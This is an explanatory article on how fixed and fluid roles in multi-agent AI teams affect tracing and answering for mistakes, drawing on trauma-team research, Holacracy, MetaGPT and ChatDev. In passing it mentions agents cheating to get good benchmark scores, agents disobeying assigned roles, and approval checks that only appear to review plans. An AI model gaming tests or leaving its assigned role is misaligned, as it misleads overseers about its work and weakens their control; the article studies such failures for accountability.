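# Fixed and Fluid Roles in Multi-Agent AI Systems and Their Effect on Accountability

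## Roles in AI teams and what accountability requires

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on one task or in one shared environment. Each agent usually has a role, such as planning, writing code or checking it. Designers can fix these roles from start to finish, or make them fluid, so that the agents themselves or a coordinating agent change them during the work. The choice affects how well the team performs, which is what most experiments have measured. It also affects accountability after a failure, when somebody has to work out which agent made the mistake, whether anyone could have caught it, and which person or organisation must answer for it.

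### Agents and their logs

An agent is built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. By itself, the model takes in text and returns text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the other software an agent needs. A program called the harness runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out with a tool and returns the result, and the model uses that result to plan again. The framework does not count a system without this loop as an agent. Further software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and sometimes a memory. The harness can also pause the loop at set points until a person approves the next action, so an agent's freedom depends on the software around the model as well as on the model.

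Each pass through the loop can leave a trace, and the execution log records these traces in time order. Suppose one agent asks another to clear out old test files. The log would hold the request, the delete command that the second agent ran, the tool's reply that 212 files were deleted, and the message reporting the job done. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), a paper on testing agents with benchmarks, divides this kind of material into what the agent received before it acted, the loop itself, and the final output. The first part is easy to overlook. It includes the task, the constraints, the available tools and the conditions for stopping, and an investigator needs it along with the record of actions to tell whether an agent got a good test score by cheating. An investigator also needs it to establish roles, because a record that 212 files were deleted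 does not show whether deleting files was that agent's job.

### The four parts of a role

The word "role" covers an agent's instructions, its tasks, its permissions, and its responsibility for the outcome. These usually go together, but they can be separated, as in this example of a small team. Suppose someone uses Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to repair the login page of their company's website. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which one agent, the lead, launches others as teammates and coordinates them. Here the lead launches a programmer and a security reviewer. The reviewer comes from a reusable role definition, a file containing instructions and a list of tools.

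While the reviewer is working, the user can open its session and tell it to grade every finding by severity. This changes the reviewer's instructions, but its audit task and tools stay the same.

When the reviewer finishes the audit, it can pick the next free item from the team's shared list, such as writing tests for the password reset. Its task has then changed, but its instructions still describe a security reviewer and every message it sends still carries that name.

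The user can also change the reviewer's permission mode, the setting that determines which actions need a person's approval. A reviewer that previously needed approval to edit a file can then edit files without it, including the code it is checking. Its name and instructions do not show this change. An organisation that relies on separation of duties, the rule that no single party may complete a sensitive operation alone, no longer has a second party, even though the reviewer's documented role is the same.

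Finally, the company might transfer responsibility for the website from one manager to another. The software stays the same, but a different person now has to answer for a faulty login.

That last part lies outside the software. Telling an agent in a prompt that it is "responsible for the login module" only gives it a task. Reid and colleagues caution that when they use words such as "planning" and "reasoning" for agents, they are describing patterns of behaviour and not implying moral agency, and the same caution is needed for "responsible".

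Even at the start of a job, a role's description may not match its permissions. In Claude Code, a teammate running inside the lead's own terminal can still message other agents even if its role definition forbids the messaging tool. Someone who read only the definition would wrongly conclude that the teammate could not have passed anything on.

### Who assigns, when, and what changes

Calling a team "fixed" or "fluid" therefore leaves a good deal open. A designer may hand out the roles, or a coordinator may, or each agent may choose for itself. The assignment may happen before the work, afresh for each task, or in the middle of one. And any of the four parts may be the one that moves. The login team gives a different answer for each part:

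| Part of the role | Who sets it | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The author of the role definition and the lead; the user can add more | At any time, by message |
| Tasks | The lead, or the teammate by claiming one | Between tasks, or when the lead reassigns stuck work |
| Permissions | The role definition lists the tools; the permission mode normally comes from the lead | The user can change the mode after launch |
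| Responsibility | The company | Whenever the company decides, outside the software |

The agent that starts as lead stays lead for the whole session and cannot transfer the role to a teammate. The team therefore has a fixed coordinator, fairly fluid tasks, and permissions that only a person can loosen once work has started.

Much of the research uses a simpler division between static and dynamic role allocation. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) write role allocation as a function, *z* = ρ(*a*), where ρ gives agent *a* its role *z* from a set of possible roles. Under static allocation, designers settle ρ before the run, typically by writing a role description into each agent's prompt. A well-known case is MetaGPT, whose agents play product manager, architect and engineer. Under dynamic allocation, agents select or adjust their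 roles during the run. The survey's examples vary widely: in AutoAgents, agents choose roles from an existing pool; in AgentVerse, they can set up new teams as the task demands; and in Roma, they develop specialities through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, without being assigned them.

The function as written does not depend on time, which suits fixed roles. Fluid roles require ρ(*a*, *t*), the role of agent *a* at time *t*. Anyone investigating a mistake needs to know the agent's role when the mistake occurred, and a list of roles from the start of the run may be out of date by then.

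In their survey, Qi and colleagues judge that static role allocation draws clear boundaries and reduces both ambiguity and coordination effort, but is rigid when the task changes. Dynamic allocation adapts, but the agents must keep checking the state of the task, the available resources and one another's roles. These judgements concern results, and Qi and colleagues are more tentative about accountability. They suggest that the way a team is organised shapes which failures anyone can observe and attribute, and that earlier surveys have left this link underexplored. Their formal definition of a multi-agent system includes the agents, a shared environment, a communication protocol, a pattern of connections and a set of collaboration policies, but not a person who answers for what the system does.

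### Four questions about accountability

An action is accountable when people can trace it, explain it and correct it, and when an identified person or organisation answers for it. In practice, people need to know what happened, who did it, who could have stopped it and who answers for it.

A good execution log shows most of what happened, but it may not show which agent did it if it identifies agents only by role. If three agents have taken turns as "reviewer", the entry "reviewer approved the change" could refer to any of them. The US standards agency NIST collects several definitions of accountability from computer security, and most of them require that an entity's actions can be traced "uniquely to that entity". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists traceable identity and auditability as separate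 principles among its ten for managing the risks of agents. Teams with fluid roles therefore must give each agent a stable identity. Role names can be enough if roles are fixed and each role has only one agent, at least until someone replaces an agent halfway through.

To find out who could have stopped a mistake, an investigator needs the log of inputs, which shows what each party had seen, and a record of permissions, which shows what each could block. Role names can mislead here too. In the Claude Code teams, a teammate launched in planning mode must send its plan to the lead for approval before starting, but Anthropic explains that Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without any review by the lead. Someone who saw the request and approval in a record might well conclude that the lead had reviewed the plan. The real chance to intervene comes later, when the teammate's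 edits and commands go through the ordinary permission checks.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An AI agent can produce an explanation on request, but it is hard to see what it would mean for one to lose its job or reputation, so the actor in Bovens's sense has to be the person or institution that deployed or supervised it.

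This definition requires much more than the security engineers' definitions do. A team of agents with flawless logs and unique identifiers, run by a company where nobody has to explain anything to anyone, would satisfy most of the NIST definitions but not Bovens's. He considers openness necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing a record does not ensure that anyone in particular will scrutinize it. He also distinguishes accountability from control, because giving orders in advance directs conduct but does not oblige anyone to justify it afterwards.

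### The problem of many hands

All four questions become harder as the number of contributors grows. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) argues that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson rejected two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together, because both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each individual's conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether that person could have acted otherwise.

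Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, discusses excuses that pose a problem for this test. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an organisation, where people in similar posts can replace one another, but accepting it would excuse all of them. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. The same excuse could apply in AI teams. Many of the systems that Qi and colleagues review run every agent on the same underlying model, so another agent in the same position might well have made the same mistake. It is still worth finding the agent that made it, but the cause may lie in the shared model or the instructions, in which case replacing the agent would not fix the problem.

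Bovens lists four ways a forum can deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual for their own contribution. He finds the individual approach the most morally adequate. It also needs the most evidence about who did what, so a poor log weakens it the most. A customer who wants compensation for a faulty login can turn to the company, but an engineer who wants to prevent another fault has to trace this one to an individual contribution.

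Those who contribute to an AI team's actions fall into two layers. The outer layer is the people and firms that made the team possible, including the model's developer, the toolmakers, the company that deployed it and the user. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes responsibility, control and knowledge as so scattered across this layer that no participant has a complete view of the risks, and says that interaction between agents makes the problem worse. The inner layer is the agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that make it hard to assign clearly. The choice between fixed and fluid roles directly affects the inner layer but has little effect on the outer one, because the model developer and toolmakers keep the same position however the agents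 divide the work.

### The argument on each side

The case for fixed roles is that everyone knows in advance what to expect of each agent and can check its conduct against that. Thompson argues that a disaster always has many causes, and that when people single out one, they often ask whose conduct departed from what they had a right to expect. An oil executive who neglected a duty may deserve to be named first for a spill, even if the workers on the rig contributed more to it. If checking the login code was never anyone's job, no agent neglected a duty by not checking it, and even a detailed log of how the faulty code went live will not show which agent fell short.

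Those who favour fluid roles reply that a designer cannot foresee everything a job will need, and that each task should go to the agent best placed to do it. By the middle of the job, that may be the agent that has already read the relevant files, or the one that is free. A less common argument is that fluid roles can help accountability, because the agent that knows most about a piece of work has the best chance of noticing a problem with it, and a rigid division of labour can keep that agent away from it.

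Thompson and Bovens wrote about officials and offer no measurements, so their arguments apply to AI teams only by analogy. But Thompson's proposed remedy bears on how much the two sides disagree. He would appoint named overseers to monitor and correct an organisation's structure, which he admits means creating more hands, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities". This would establish who is accountable without requiring the people or agents being overseen to keep the same tasks from hour to hour.

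## Hospital trauma teams and research on role clarity

In a hospital trauma team, the person giving orders can change several times in an hour while everyone's rank stays the same. Researchers have studied these teams closely, and have also measured how well people perform when they understand their roles. Most of this work is about performance, and accountability comes up mainly in interviews with staff.

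### How trauma teams pass the lead around

Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamic Delegation*, studied the unit that receives new patients at an American trauma centre. They gave the centre a pseudonym, but Knowledge at Wharton, published by Klein's business school, identified it as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore. The centre admits more than 7,000 patients a year. A team forms around each patient and usually exists for 15 to 60 minutes. It includes an attending surgeon (the senior doctor), a fellow (a doctor doing an extra year of training), several residents (less experienced doctors), an anaesthesiologist, a nurse and a technician. Some members have never met, because residents stay for only a month or two.

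The researchers interviewed 33 staff members and spent about 250 hours watching the treatment of some 175 patients. After a first round of interviews and observation, they wrote a tentative account of how leadership worked. In the second round, they showed it to new interviewees and asked whether it was right. About 40 per cent accepted it entirely, and the rest suggested changes. This is a reasonable way to learn how staff understand their own system, although people may be more likely to agree with a conclusion once they have seen it.

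Staff gave conflicting answers when the researchers asked who led the team. Most named three leaders: the attending, the fellow and the resident who had admitted the patient. Klein and colleagues concluded that leadership belonged to those three positions rather than to particular people. But staff expected only one of the three to be the active leader at any moment, deciding on the treatment plan and directing the others.

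In one case, the attending sat about eight feet from the bed taking notes while the fellow ran the treatment of a car-crash victim. When the patient moaned in pain, the attending went to the bedside, questioned the fellow, ordered tests and procedures, and returned to the chair. The lead had passed from the fellow to the attending and back within minutes. The researchers use the term "dynamic delegation" for senior doctors repeatedly handing the active lead to junior ones and taking it back.

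Who leads depends most on the patient's condition. A senior doctor is more likely to take over when the injuries are more urgent or unfamiliar, and in a routine case the attending may leave. Some seniors also like to do everything themselves. Seniors hand over more readily when they trust the junior doctor and their own ability to repair a mistake. One attending told residents, "Whatever you screw up, I can fix," and added that they should not be doing any procedure for which this was untrue.

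The ranks are fixed, so a fellow can overrule a resident and an attending can overrule both, but a junior doctor can't overrule a senior one. The task of directing treatment passes between doctors, but the senior doctor remains responsible and can take it back. One attending described signing for the nurses' actions as if the attending had ordered them, which lets nurses work almost independently while a named doctor answers for what they do.

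Several things keep this from causing confusion. Written protocols cover the first minutes of treatment, so everyone knows the first steps no matter who is leading. The nurses, many of whom have worked there for years, watch the residents and fetch the attending if they see a mistake, even though nurses rank below residents. Junior doctors tolerate interruptions more easily because they know they will soon move on.

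Many handovers are unannounced, which weakens accountability. One resident described stepping aside when a fellow or attending appeared at the bedside. Another said that seniors start speaking up more and everyone then treats them as in charge. People in the room can follow this, but someone who reads the patient's chart a month later may not be able to tell who was leading when a decision went wrong. An AI team that copied the practice would need to record each handover in its execution log.

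Klein and colleagues suggest that dynamic delegation helps teams treat patients reliably while training beginners, but they did not measure either effect. They studied one centre, did not compare more and less successful teams, and lacked the medical training to judge the care. They also doubt that the practice encourages creativity or learning by the team as a whole, because it reinforces differences in status. Still, their study is good evidence that fixed authority and a changing leader can coexist.

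### Stable positions with changing staff

*Team Scaffolds* (Valentine and Edmondson, 2015) reports measurements from one hospital emergency department before and after a reorganisation. Under the old system, each patient's chart lay on a counter. Any free nurse picked it up, did the first part of the work and put it back for any free resident, who then left it for any free attending. This kept everyone busy, but staff recalled that they often didn't know who else was treating their patient or where to find them.

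The hospital then divided the department into four "pods", each with its own beds, computers and queue of patients. Each pod had places for one attending, one or two residents and usually three nurses. Managers assigned people to pods more or less at random for each shift, and because shifts overlapped, everyone in a pod could change within five hours while the positions and the queue stayed the same. Valentine and Edmondson call such a structure a team scaffold, meaning a bounded set of roles whose occupants are jointly responsible for a whole piece of work.

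They used 18 months of medical records, six from before the change and twelve from after it, to work out which staff had treated the same patients together. They analyzed 42,595 provider-days, each representing one staff member's work in a 24-hour period.

| Measure | Before the pods | After the pods |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a patient spent in the department | 8.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Colleagues each staff member worked with in 24 hours | 17.1 | 12.8 |
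| Patients shared with each of those colleagues | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Patients who died in the department | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| Heart attack patients who died within 30 days | 15.8% | 15.5% |

By an estimate that allows for earlier trends, the day of the week and differences between staff members, patients got through about three hours, or nearly 40 per cent, faster. About 38 per cent of the pods' effect was associated with the fall in the number of colleagues each person had to deal with. Differences in death rates were not statistically significant, and the available measures of quality, which are rough, do not show that care became better or worse.

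It is harder to tell how much of this came from the pods' membership rules. The same redesign standardised procedures, added computer alerts for patients who had waited too long and put doctors and nurses at the same workstation. The department had also been performing so badly that a national benchmarking group counted it as an outlier, so it had plenty of room to improve. Rivalry may have helped too. Staff joked about "Pod Wars", and some nurses complained that people no longer helped other pods.

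Nurses, residents and attendings kept the same roles throughout, apart from small swaps such as a resident doing a nurse's task in a busy hour, so the hospital did not switch between fixed and fluid roles. The comparison is between two ways of grouping people whose roles were already clear. In the looser grouping, clear roles were not enough to make them work together well.

The evidence on accountability comes from interviews, including 20 with doctors and nurses a year after the change. They said they now knew whom to ask about a delay and felt entitled to an explanation. "You cannot hide from the pod," said one attending, who recalled that doctors used to pick the charts they preferred. Tracing was already possible before the pods, because the old records linked each patient to the staff who had treated them, and the researchers used those links to measure the old system. By the staff's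 account, the pods gave them colleagues who would ask questions, which is close to what Bovens means by a forum. Valentine and Edmondson caution that memories of the old system could be biased, and they did not count how often staff traced or corrected an error.

### What role clarity is worth

In both hospitals, strangers can work together because each knows what the other's position involves. Psychologists have tried to measure this kind of knowledge across many workplaces. Rizzo, House and Lirtzman (1970) developed the standard questionnaires for role ambiguity and role conflict. QIC-WD's research summary *Role Stress* describes ambiguity as a lack of information and conflict as too much contradictory information. A code reviewer faces ambiguity when they do not know whether reviewers may edit the code, and conflict when one manager wants quick approvals and another wants every line tested.

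Six of the questionnaire's items concern ambiguity and eight concern conflict. In a teaching version, McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise*, people rate their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale. Agreeing with a statement such as "I know exactly what is expected of me" indicates low ambiguity, while agreeing with one such as "I work on unnecessary things" counts towards conflict. Rizzo and colleagues analysed managers' answers and found that ambiguity and conflict were independent of each other.

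About 85 per cent of the studies that Jackson and Schuler (1985) reviewed in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity and Role Conflict* used these few questions. *An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales*, which tested the questionnaire on 540 people, found that social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a person look good, affected answers about ambiguity but not answers about conflict.

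Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, combined the results of earlier studies to see how these scores relate to job performance. Role ambiguity had a correlation of −0.21 with performance, meaning that people who were less sure of their role tended to perform somewhat worse. Role conflict was almost unrelated to performance, with a correlation of −0.07.

Both figures include a correction for measurement error. Two supervisors may rate the same worker differently, and this noise makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. The usual correction is

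ρ = *r* / √(*r*ₓₓ · *r*ᵧᵧ)

where *r* is the correlation in the data, and *r*ₓₓ and *r*ᵧᵧ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. If the reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.5, for example, an observed correlation of −0.13 would become −0.21. The corrected figure estimates how ambiguity and performance are related, and an employer comparing actual questionnaires with actual ratings should expect a weaker link.

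Squaring −0.21 gives about 0.04, so differences in role ambiguity account for roughly 4 per cent of the variation in performance. For role conflict the figure is about half of one per cent. If role ambiguity and performance both follow a normal distribution, about 57 of every 100 workers with clearer roles than the median will also perform above the median, compared with 50 if there were no relationship. The relationship is too weak to predict how one worker will do, but it could matter to an employer with thousands of staff, and Tubre and Collins argue against dismissing it. The correlation with ambiguity also varied with the type of job and with who rated the performance, so −0.21 is an average that may not fit a given workplace.

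Such a correlation does not show that clearer roles cause better work. Struggling workers may become unsure what their boss wants, and a good manager may produce both clarity and good results. Few early studies tried to separate these explanations. *A Path Analytic Study of the Consequences of Role Conflict* (1981) counted only three attempts at causal analysis by 1977.

Designers can also infer little from the correlation about whether to fix roles, because fixed roles are not necessarily clearer than changing ones. A trauma resident can know exactly when to give up the lead even though the lead changes by the minute, and an office worker can hold one job for ten years without understanding its purpose. The correlation also doesn't show whether anyone could trace a mistake, because the outcome measured was job performance.

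### Letting staff redefine their roles

Holacracy is a way of running an organisation in which people hold several small roles instead of one job, and can rewrite those roles as the work changes. The online shoe retailer Zappos is its best-known adopter. Harvard Business Review's *The Zappos Holacracy Experiment* (2016) is an interview with Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School and John Bunch, who led the change at Zappos. They had just written an article on holacracy with colleagues.

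Bunch explained that Zappos employees could look through open roles on an internal "Role Marketplace" and volunteer for them. A Lead Link then chose who would fill each role in a team. The company had about 150 managers under the old structure and more than 350 Lead Links under the new one. Bernstein therefore objected to the word "bossless." There were now more roles than there had been people, so there was more to manage.

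Under the *Holacracy Constitution*, the rulebook that organisations adopt, each team defines these changing roles through a formal process of proposals and objections. A role has a name and usually a purpose, along with "domains", which are things only it controls, and "accountabilities", which are its continuing activities. In one example on GlassFrog, a web application for keeping role records, a team secretary's accountabilities include scheduling meetings and publishing their decisions. Accountabilities are tasks, despite the name, while domains are closer to permissions, so a reader can see separately what a role is meant to do and what it may control.

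The rules also assign any unfilled role to the team leader by default, so a duty does not lapse when someone moves on. But several people can hold the same role at once, so an investigator needs the history of assignments as well as the definition of the role.

Bunch said a holacratic company probably has more structure than a traditional one, because anyone can look up what each role involves. If so, people can have fluid roles and still know what to expect of one another, as long as somebody keeps the records current. But Bunch was describing a project he ran, and Harvard Business Review gives no measurements of performance or accountability. He acknowledged that productivity dipped while staff learned the system, and said pay was harder to set for people who did several kinds of work. Bernstein said the return on being more adaptable was hard to measure.

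Nonprofit Quarterly reports complaints that self-management takes time away from work and leaves people with too many roles. According to Workable, a recruiting software company, nearly three in ten Zappos employees took buyouts or left after the chief executive issued an ultimatum about the new system. Some may have left for the money, so the number is not a reliable measure of how employees felt about fluid roles. In *Self-managing organizations*, published the year after the interview, Lee and Edmondson (2017) still saw a need for new theory and research on such organisations.

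### Which findings carry over to AI agents

All of this research depends on facts about people, some of which do not hold for agents. Switching roles is harder for people. A nurse cannot become a surgeon halfway through an operation, and Zappos had to spend time training staff in its new system, whereas a designer can replace an agent's instructions in seconds. Switching still takes agents some work, although one large experiment has led to the claim that it has no overhead. An agent that takes over a task has to read the relevant files, and the other agents have to find out that it has taken over. Everyone in a trauma bay sees the attending walk to the bedside, but agents in separate sessions see only the messages and files that reach them. After an unannounced handover, two of them might both act as leader, or neither might.

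People also keep their memories when they change roles. A programmer reviewing their own code remembers why they took each shortcut and may be inclined to excuse it. With agents, the designer can choose whether the agent carries the whole conversation into its new role or starts afresh with only the new instructions. A fresh start removes the earlier reasoning, but also the knowledge of the work that may have been the reason for choosing that agent. The choice also affects any later inquiry. A hospital can ask a fellow the following week what they were thinking, but an agent restarted without its memory can only consult the log.

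Reputation mattered in the trauma unit even though its positions were impersonal. Seniors gave a junior doctor more or less freedom depending on what they had seen of that person, and one resident thought two days were enough to tell who was competent. A coordinator agent can do the same only if the system stores past results and shows them to it. Such results could be more informative than a human reputation, because what one agent does is evidence about every other agent with the same model, instructions and tools. But the results go out of date when someone changes any of these, and a "reviewer" with an excellent record may keep its name after its model has been replaced.

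Fear of blame is harder to transfer to AI agents. Staff attributed some of the pods' success to social pressure, since nobody wanted to be in the losing pod or let down the people sitting beside them. Fear had also done harm. One nurse remembered having to approach doctors timidly across the room under the old system. Designers should not count on an agent to work more carefully because a teammate might reproach it. They can still copy the parts of the pod that don't depend on feelings, such as a clear list of members and a shared queue. In place of social pressure, they would need compulsory checks and people outside the team who know they will have to explain its failures.

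Agents are also easy to copy, whereas the trauma unit passes the lead around partly because it has few senior doctors and needs to train more. When two patients arrive together, the attending has to trust the fellow with one of them. An AI system can often start another agent instead, so the programming agent doesn't also have to act as reviewer. This weakens one practical argument for fluid roles, though each copy uses computing power and has to be briefed on the task.

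Delegating leadership to junior doctors was acceptable in the trauma unit because someone more skilled was ready to take over, and because nurses with different training and longer experience were watching. Copies of the same model don't reproduce this safeguard, since the agent that takes over may be no more capable than the one it replaces. To provide the same safeguard, a designer would probably have to put a stronger model or a person in the senior position.

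## MetaGPT and the fixed-role software pipeline

As in the trauma unit, a new architect or tester at a software company already knows roughly what the job involves. In 2023, several groups of researchers tried to use this advantage by prompting language models to play a software company's staff. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge et al., 2023) gave five agents permanent roles and required each to pass a standard document to the next. The experiments measured the quality and cost of the resulting programs. They did not test whether anyone could trace a mistake, although the documents should make that easier.

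### Five roles and their documents

Each role has a name, a goal, constraints and tools. For example, the product manager can search the web, and the engineer can run code.

| Role | Works from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | A requirements document, with goals, user stories and a look at competing products |
| Architect | The requirements | A list of files, the data structures and a diagram of how the parts call one another |
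| Project manager | The design | A list of tasks, one for each code file |
| Engineer | The tasks and the design | The code |
| Tester | The code | Unit tests, short programs that each check one part of the code |

The agents communicate through documents instead of conversation. They publish the documents to a shared pool, and each agent watches for the kinds relevant to its role and starts once it has everything it needs. Hong and colleagues chose documents because a message can become distorted as it passes through a series of conversations, as in the game of telephone.

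The MetaGPT paper illustrates the process with a user who asks for a Python program "such that you can draw an image with it". The product manager instead writes that "the boss" wants a colour meter, which shows the red, green and blue values of any point on the screen, and compares five rival colour pickers. The architect names the package "color_meter", lists four files and, under a heading for anything unclear, writes "The requirement is clear to me." The project manager makes each file a task. The engineer's colour picker file has a button that opens a palette and stores the user's choice, and the tester writes tests that check that the stored colour starts as black and can change to white.

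The final screenshot and the labels on the design diagrams show a drawing app, so Hong and colleagues probably printed documents from two different runs. Even so, the example shows that a handoff document can make an error easy to find. Anyone who compares the request with the first line of the requirements will see the mismatch without reading any code. The tests would not reveal it, because a button that stores a colour is equally correct in a drawing app and a colour meter. As printed, the tests would not run anyway, since the line that imports the colour picker is disabled.

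### What the extra roles added

To test whether the roles were useful, Hong and colleagues ran two programming tasks with different combinations of them. They scored each program from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the corrections, each up to three lines long, that a person had to make. They left the tester role out of this comparison.

| Team | Cost | Human corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
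| Engineer only | $0.92 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Engineer and product manager | $1.06 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager and project manager | $1.25 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Engineer, product manager and architect | $1.20 | 4 | 2.5 |
| All four | $1.39 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Removing the architect from the full team cut the score from 4.0 to 2.0, and removing the project manager cut it to 2.5. These differences are large but come from only two tasks. Each extra role also added a document and another round of work by the model. Hong and colleagues did not test a single agent writing all the documents in turn, so the benefit may have come from writing out the plans rather than from dividing the work among roles.

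Their results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, give some reason to suspect this. MetaGPT, using OpenAI's GPT-4, solved 85.9 per cent at the first attempt. GPT-4 alone averaged 81.2 per cent when Hong and colleagues ran it and extracted the code from its replies more carefully, well above the 67 per cent OpenAI had published. They also attribute 4.2 points of MetaGPT's score to a step in which the engineer runs the code and fixes any errors. Without that step, MetaGPT would have scored about 81.7 per cent, almost the same as GPT-4 alone. Short problems leave little for an architect to do, so roles may still help on larger projects.

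Hong and colleagues added the step of running the code because early versions of MetaGPT missed errors during review. The engineer writes tests for its own code, runs them and tries up to three times to fix any failure. On seven larger projects, this reduced the average number of human corrections from 2.25 to 0.83. Running the code checks it without relying on the model's assessment. But the engineer still chooses what to test, so its tests are a weaker safeguard than tests written by someone else.

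### ChatDev's conversations

In *ChatDev*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) built their simulated company around dialogue. They divided the work into design, coding and testing, and split these phases into smaller tasks. Two agents handle each task, such as a programmer and a reviewer discussing bugs. One gives instructions and the other proposes solutions until they agree or reach a limit of ten rounds. ChatDev's designers fixed the sequence of roles in advance, but an agent's role may change with the phase, according to *Think-on-Process* (2024), which uses ChatDev to carry out its own plans.

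Qian and colleagues tested the effect of the roles by deleting the role descriptions from the prompts while keeping the same phases and conversations. The share of programs that ran fell from 88 to 58 per cent, and an overall quality score fell from 0.40 to 0.22. Without the descriptions, programmers tended to write programs with no graphical interface, and reviewers made only general comments.

This is better evidence than MetaGPT's that role descriptions affect results, because the amount of conversation did not depend on adding agents. But the descriptions contained useful advice, such as a preference for graphical interfaces, and a single agent might have benefited from the same advice. The quality score is also rough. It multiplies the share of programs without unfinished sections, the share that run, and a measure of how similar the code is to the request, so a chess program that allows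 illegal moves could still score well.

The MetaGPT and ChatDev teams each reported that their own system beat the other's. Hong and colleagues gave MetaGPT 3.75 out of 4 and ChatDev 2.25, while Qian and colleagues gave ChatDev a quality score of 0.40 and MetaGPT 0.15. The teams used different tasks and measures, so the results do not show whether agents produce better software by exchanging documents or by conversing.

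MetaGPT and ChatDev differ in how easily someone could trace a fault. In MetaGPT, each document has a single author. In ChatDev, two agents negotiate each solution, and only the agreed solution goes to the next phase. If a feature is missing, an investigator has to read the dialogue to learn whether one agent didn't request it or the other didn't supply it.

### Following a fault back through the documents

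Suppose a user asked MetaGPT for a drawing app with an undo button and received one without it. An investigator can look for the button in the requirements, then in the design, the task list and the code. If it is in the requirements but not in the design, the architect dropped it. If it is in every document but missing from the program, the engineer failed to build it and the tester failed to notice. The investigator can trace the error to a role because each role's duties are fixed in advance.

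*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous AI systems, identifies three places for checks: the role and task specifications, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the finished work. MetaGPT has all three but does not require a person to look at any of them. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that users have difficulty interrupting an agent or restarting the work from a chosen point. A user who spots the colour meter in the requirements may therefore have to let the agents finish building it or stop the whole run.

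The MetaGPT paper also states that the human engineers who use MetaGPT are responsible for the outcome. This makes someone answerable for a faulty program, which the documents alone could not do. But the engineers have a reasonable chance of preventing the fault only if they read the documents in time.

In an experimental version, the roles can also change between projects. Each agent reviews feedback from earlier projects and rewrites its own constraints before the next one, so an architect may have different instructions on the tenth project than on the first.

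### When one model fills every role

Qian and colleagues used the same model, ChatGPT-3.5, for every ChatDev role, and Hong and colleagues tried three models in MetaGPT, one at a time. The five job titles therefore don't represent five independent opinions. If a model misunderstands a programming library, it may write the mistake into the code as the engineer and then approve it as the tester.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the engineer and the tester each have a probability *p* of missing a certain kind of bug. The chance that both miss it is

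*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

where *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. If *p* is 20 per cent and the mistakes are unrelated, 4 per cent of the bugs get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12 per cent do. With a correlation of 1, it is 20 per cent, and the tester might as well not be there, even though the log shows that two roles examined the code.

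Neither research team measured this correlation. Designers can try to reduce it by giving the tester a different model and having it work from the original request instead of the engineer's account of the code. Working from the original request also helps with mistakes made earlier in the process. MetaGPT's architect works mainly from the requirements, so a flawed requirements document can mislead every later agent, whatever model it runs on. Qi and colleagues warn that the origin of such errors can be hard to find as they spread, and researchers have since built benchmarks for finding the responsible agent.

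### How often agents leave their role or fail to check

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 execution logs from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. They sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking. Their study is about why tasks fail, but the categories are relevant to accountability because they separate an agent's failure to do its job from a checker's failure to notice.

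They developed the categories by reading about 150 logs. Three people then labelled small batches independently to see whether they agreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the rate at which annotators agree and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means they do no better than chance, and 1 means they always agree. On the first five logs, kappa was only 0.24. The annotators revised the definitions and reached 0.92 on five new logs and 0.84 on five more. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of those two later rounds, so it rests on very few logs. An AI model labelled most of the remaining logs, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

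Agents disobeying their assigned role made up 1.5 per cent of the failures. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2 per cent, and incorrect checks another 9.1 per cent. In an earlier version of the study, with just over 200 logs, these shares were 0.5, 6.8 and 6.7 per cent. The numbers depend on the sample, but in both versions checking failures were far more common than agents disobeying their roles.

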